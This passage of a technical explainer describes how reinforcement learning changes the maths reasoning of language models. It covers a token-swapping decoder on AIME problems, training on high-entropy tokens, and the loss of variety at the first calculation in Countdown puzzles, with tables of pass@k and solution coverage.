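One AIME problem asks for the number of pairs of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$. The equation factors into $(3x+2y)(4x-3y) = 0$, which gives one family of 67 pairs and another of 51. The base model failed in all 16 attempts, and in two of them it answered 118, the sum of 67 and 51. In one answer written with RL-Replace, the base model was about to start a new section after reaching 118, but the trained model's first choice was "Wait". The base model then wrote most of a check for overlap, found that both families contain $(0,0)$, and answered 117.

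Words such as "Wait" are a small part of what the trained model contributes. Zhang and colleagues examined 38 successful answers to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. Three quarters of the token replacements changed ordinary wording, and 2.6% were opening words, "Wait" or the prefix "Re". The study did not test each kind of replacement separately, so some of the wording changes may not matter.

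Simple rules for inserting the same words made the base model worse. Forcing "Wait" whenever it began a new section after a formula lowered pass@1 to 4.5%. Checking helps when there is something to check, but a fixed rule also interrupts correct reasoning. Even when doubt is justified, it may not correct the error. On a rhombus problem, the trained model's "Wait" led the base model to question a false assumption, but the answer still relied on it.

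### Accuracy without the narrowing

A trained model usually solves more problems than its base model on the first attempt, but the base model catches up after many attempts. This pattern held here for the trained model but not for the mixed decoder. The table shows the percentage of the 120 AIME problems solved.

| Attempts | Base model | Trained model | RL-Replace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 19.0 |
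| 16 | 31.0 | 39.4 | 41.7 |
| 64 | 43.3 | 51.9 | 54.7 |
| 128 | 52.5 | 57.1 | 61.0 |
| 256 | 61.6 | 61.4 | 67.5 |

At 256 attempts, the decoder's lead over the trained model is 6.1 points, with a 95% interval of 0.8 to 11.0. Its lead over the base model is about as large, but the interval just includes zero. Using the trained model for 92% of the attempts and the base model for the rest gave the same pass@1 as RL-Replace, but solved only 61.5% of the problems. Combining the models within each attempt therefore solved more problems than using one model or the other for each attempt.

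RL-Replace keeps more variety because it samples from the base model wherever both models have the same first choice. Suppose the base model gives two approaches probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and training changes these to 0.95 and 0.05. The first choice is unchanged, so RL-Replace uses the base model, which takes the second approach 34% of the time at a temperature of 0.6. The trained model gives the second approach a probability of less than 1% at this temperature, so top-p sampling removes it.

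Since pass@1 hardly dropped, much of the added certainty at such points seems unnecessary for accuracy. The same training run produced the better choices and the narrowing, but one can keep most of the improvement without all of the narrowing. This doesn't prove that the narrowing caused the trained model's lower coverage, or show that training created solutions the base model could never write.

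The comparison also gives both methods the same number of attempts, although RL-Replace uses about twice as much computation per attempt because it runs both models at every step. Its advantage disappears when computation is equal. RL-Replace solved 61.0% of the problems with 128 attempts, and the trained model solved 61.4% with 256. In the 8-billion-parameter pair, the trained model was ahead on this measure, with 66.8% against 64.2%. RL-Replace is still useful for finding out what training changed.

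### Training on high-entropy tokens

The base model's uncertainty largely predicts where training will change it. Zhang and colleagues marked the 10% of positions where the base and trained models' next-token distributions differed most. A randomly chosen marked position had higher base-model entropy than a randomly chosen unmarked one about 95% of the time. But resampling at such positions with power sampling didn't raise accuracy, so choosing the right token there is harder than finding the positions.

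*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* tested whether training needs gradients from every token. The researchers ran DAPO on Qwen3 base models but kept the gradient only for the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. The table shows average accuracy on six maths tests.

| Base model | Gradient from all tokens | Gradient from the top 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4 | 64.4 |
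| Qwen3-32B | 66.6 | 70.7 |

Training on only the other 80% of tokens worked much worse. Nearly certain tokens have scores close to zero, which explains why dropping them does no harm, but not why dropping them helped the larger models. Those models also wrote longer answers (24% longer for the largest model and 61% for the middle one), which may account for part of their gain.

The model was mostly uncertain at the same positions before and after training. After 1,360 steps on the 14-billion-parameter model, 87% of the positions in the top fifth by entropy were also in the base model's top fifth. The most uncertain tokens gained entropy, but this run used DAPO's raised clipping limit, which counteracts collapse, so ordinary GRPO might have lowered their entropy instead.

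### Lost at the first calculation

High-entropy tokens occur throughout an answer, but the loss of variety may not be spread as evenly. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, located this loss using Countdown number puzzles. A program can list every valid solution to these puzzles, so researchers can see exactly which ones a model stops finding. Zhou and Li grouped the solutions by their first number and operation. For example, $4 \times 7 + 5 - 9$ and $4 \times 9 - 5 - 7$, which both make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9, are in the same group because they begin with "4 ×".

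The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO and examined a public series of GRPO checkpoints. Solution coverage here means the share of all valid solutions that appear in 320 attempts.

| Run | Pass@1, early | Pass@1, late | Solution coverage, early | Solution coverage, late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO, steps 50 and 275 | 5.1 | 28.5 | 33.7 | 11.1 |
| GRPO, steps 25 and 450 | 12.1 | 42.9 | 46.7 | 26.8 |

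A policy may stop producing a solution because it no longer starts it or because it can no longer finish it. To separate the two, Zhou and Li used early and late checkpoints to score solutions written by the listing program. In the PPO run, the log-probability of the tokens up to the first operation fell by 4.5 per token, making each about 90 times less likely. After the first operation, it fell by only 0.28 per token. In the GRPO series, the corresponding drops were 8.1 and 0.7. The comparison is somewhat biased towards this result because, once a solution has begun, the remaining arithmetic leaves fewer choices for training to change.

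A second test avoids this weakness. Zhou and Li took 28 groups of solutions that the PPO model had found at step 50 but never in 320 attempts at step 275. They supplied the first number and operation, as in "Let me try: 4 ×". The step-275 model then completed a valid solution of the required kind in 53% of attempts, compared with 48% for the step-50 model. It could still finish these solutions but no longer started them, probably because rare openings receive little reinforcement, as does the rarer of two correct answers.

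Asking the model for a different method barely helped. Mixing the weights of its later layers with those from step 50 raised solution coverage from 11.1% to 15.2% without lowering pass@1, still far below the early model's coverage. The PPO run used only one rollout per prompt and no KL penalty, so other settings might lose less coverage.

A program can't list all solutions to ordinary maths problems, so Zhou and Li measured the entropy of the first calculation in an answer. After reinforcement learning, it fell by 30% in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and by 41% in a 14-billion-parameter one. Pass@64 stayed about the same in both. A model can therefore lose ways of starting problems and still solve about as many of them within 64 attempts.

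Zhou and Li's results and the token-swapping study are compatible if accuracy and variety depend on different parts of an answer. Most of the accuracy that Zhang and colleagues recovered came from choices after the opening word, while Zhou and Li found most of the lost variety before the first operation. One could test this directly by letting the base model write up to the first calculation and the trained model finish. Zhou and Li ran a similar test when they gave a trained model first calculations that only its base model had produced. The trained model reached the right answer 85% of the time on GSM8K and 71% on MATH500, so longer solutions give more chances for later mistakes.

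Reinforcement learning doesn't always narrow the start of a response this much. OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model, was trained first to imitate example answers, then on preferences between answers, and finally with RLVR. RLVR raised its average pass@1 from 50.8% to 61.3% and its pass@64 from 78.4% to 82.8%, while the entropy of the first calculation fell by only 10%. The earlier training stages may explain this smaller drop, but OLMo-3's data and training recipe also differ from those of the Qwen models in many other ways.
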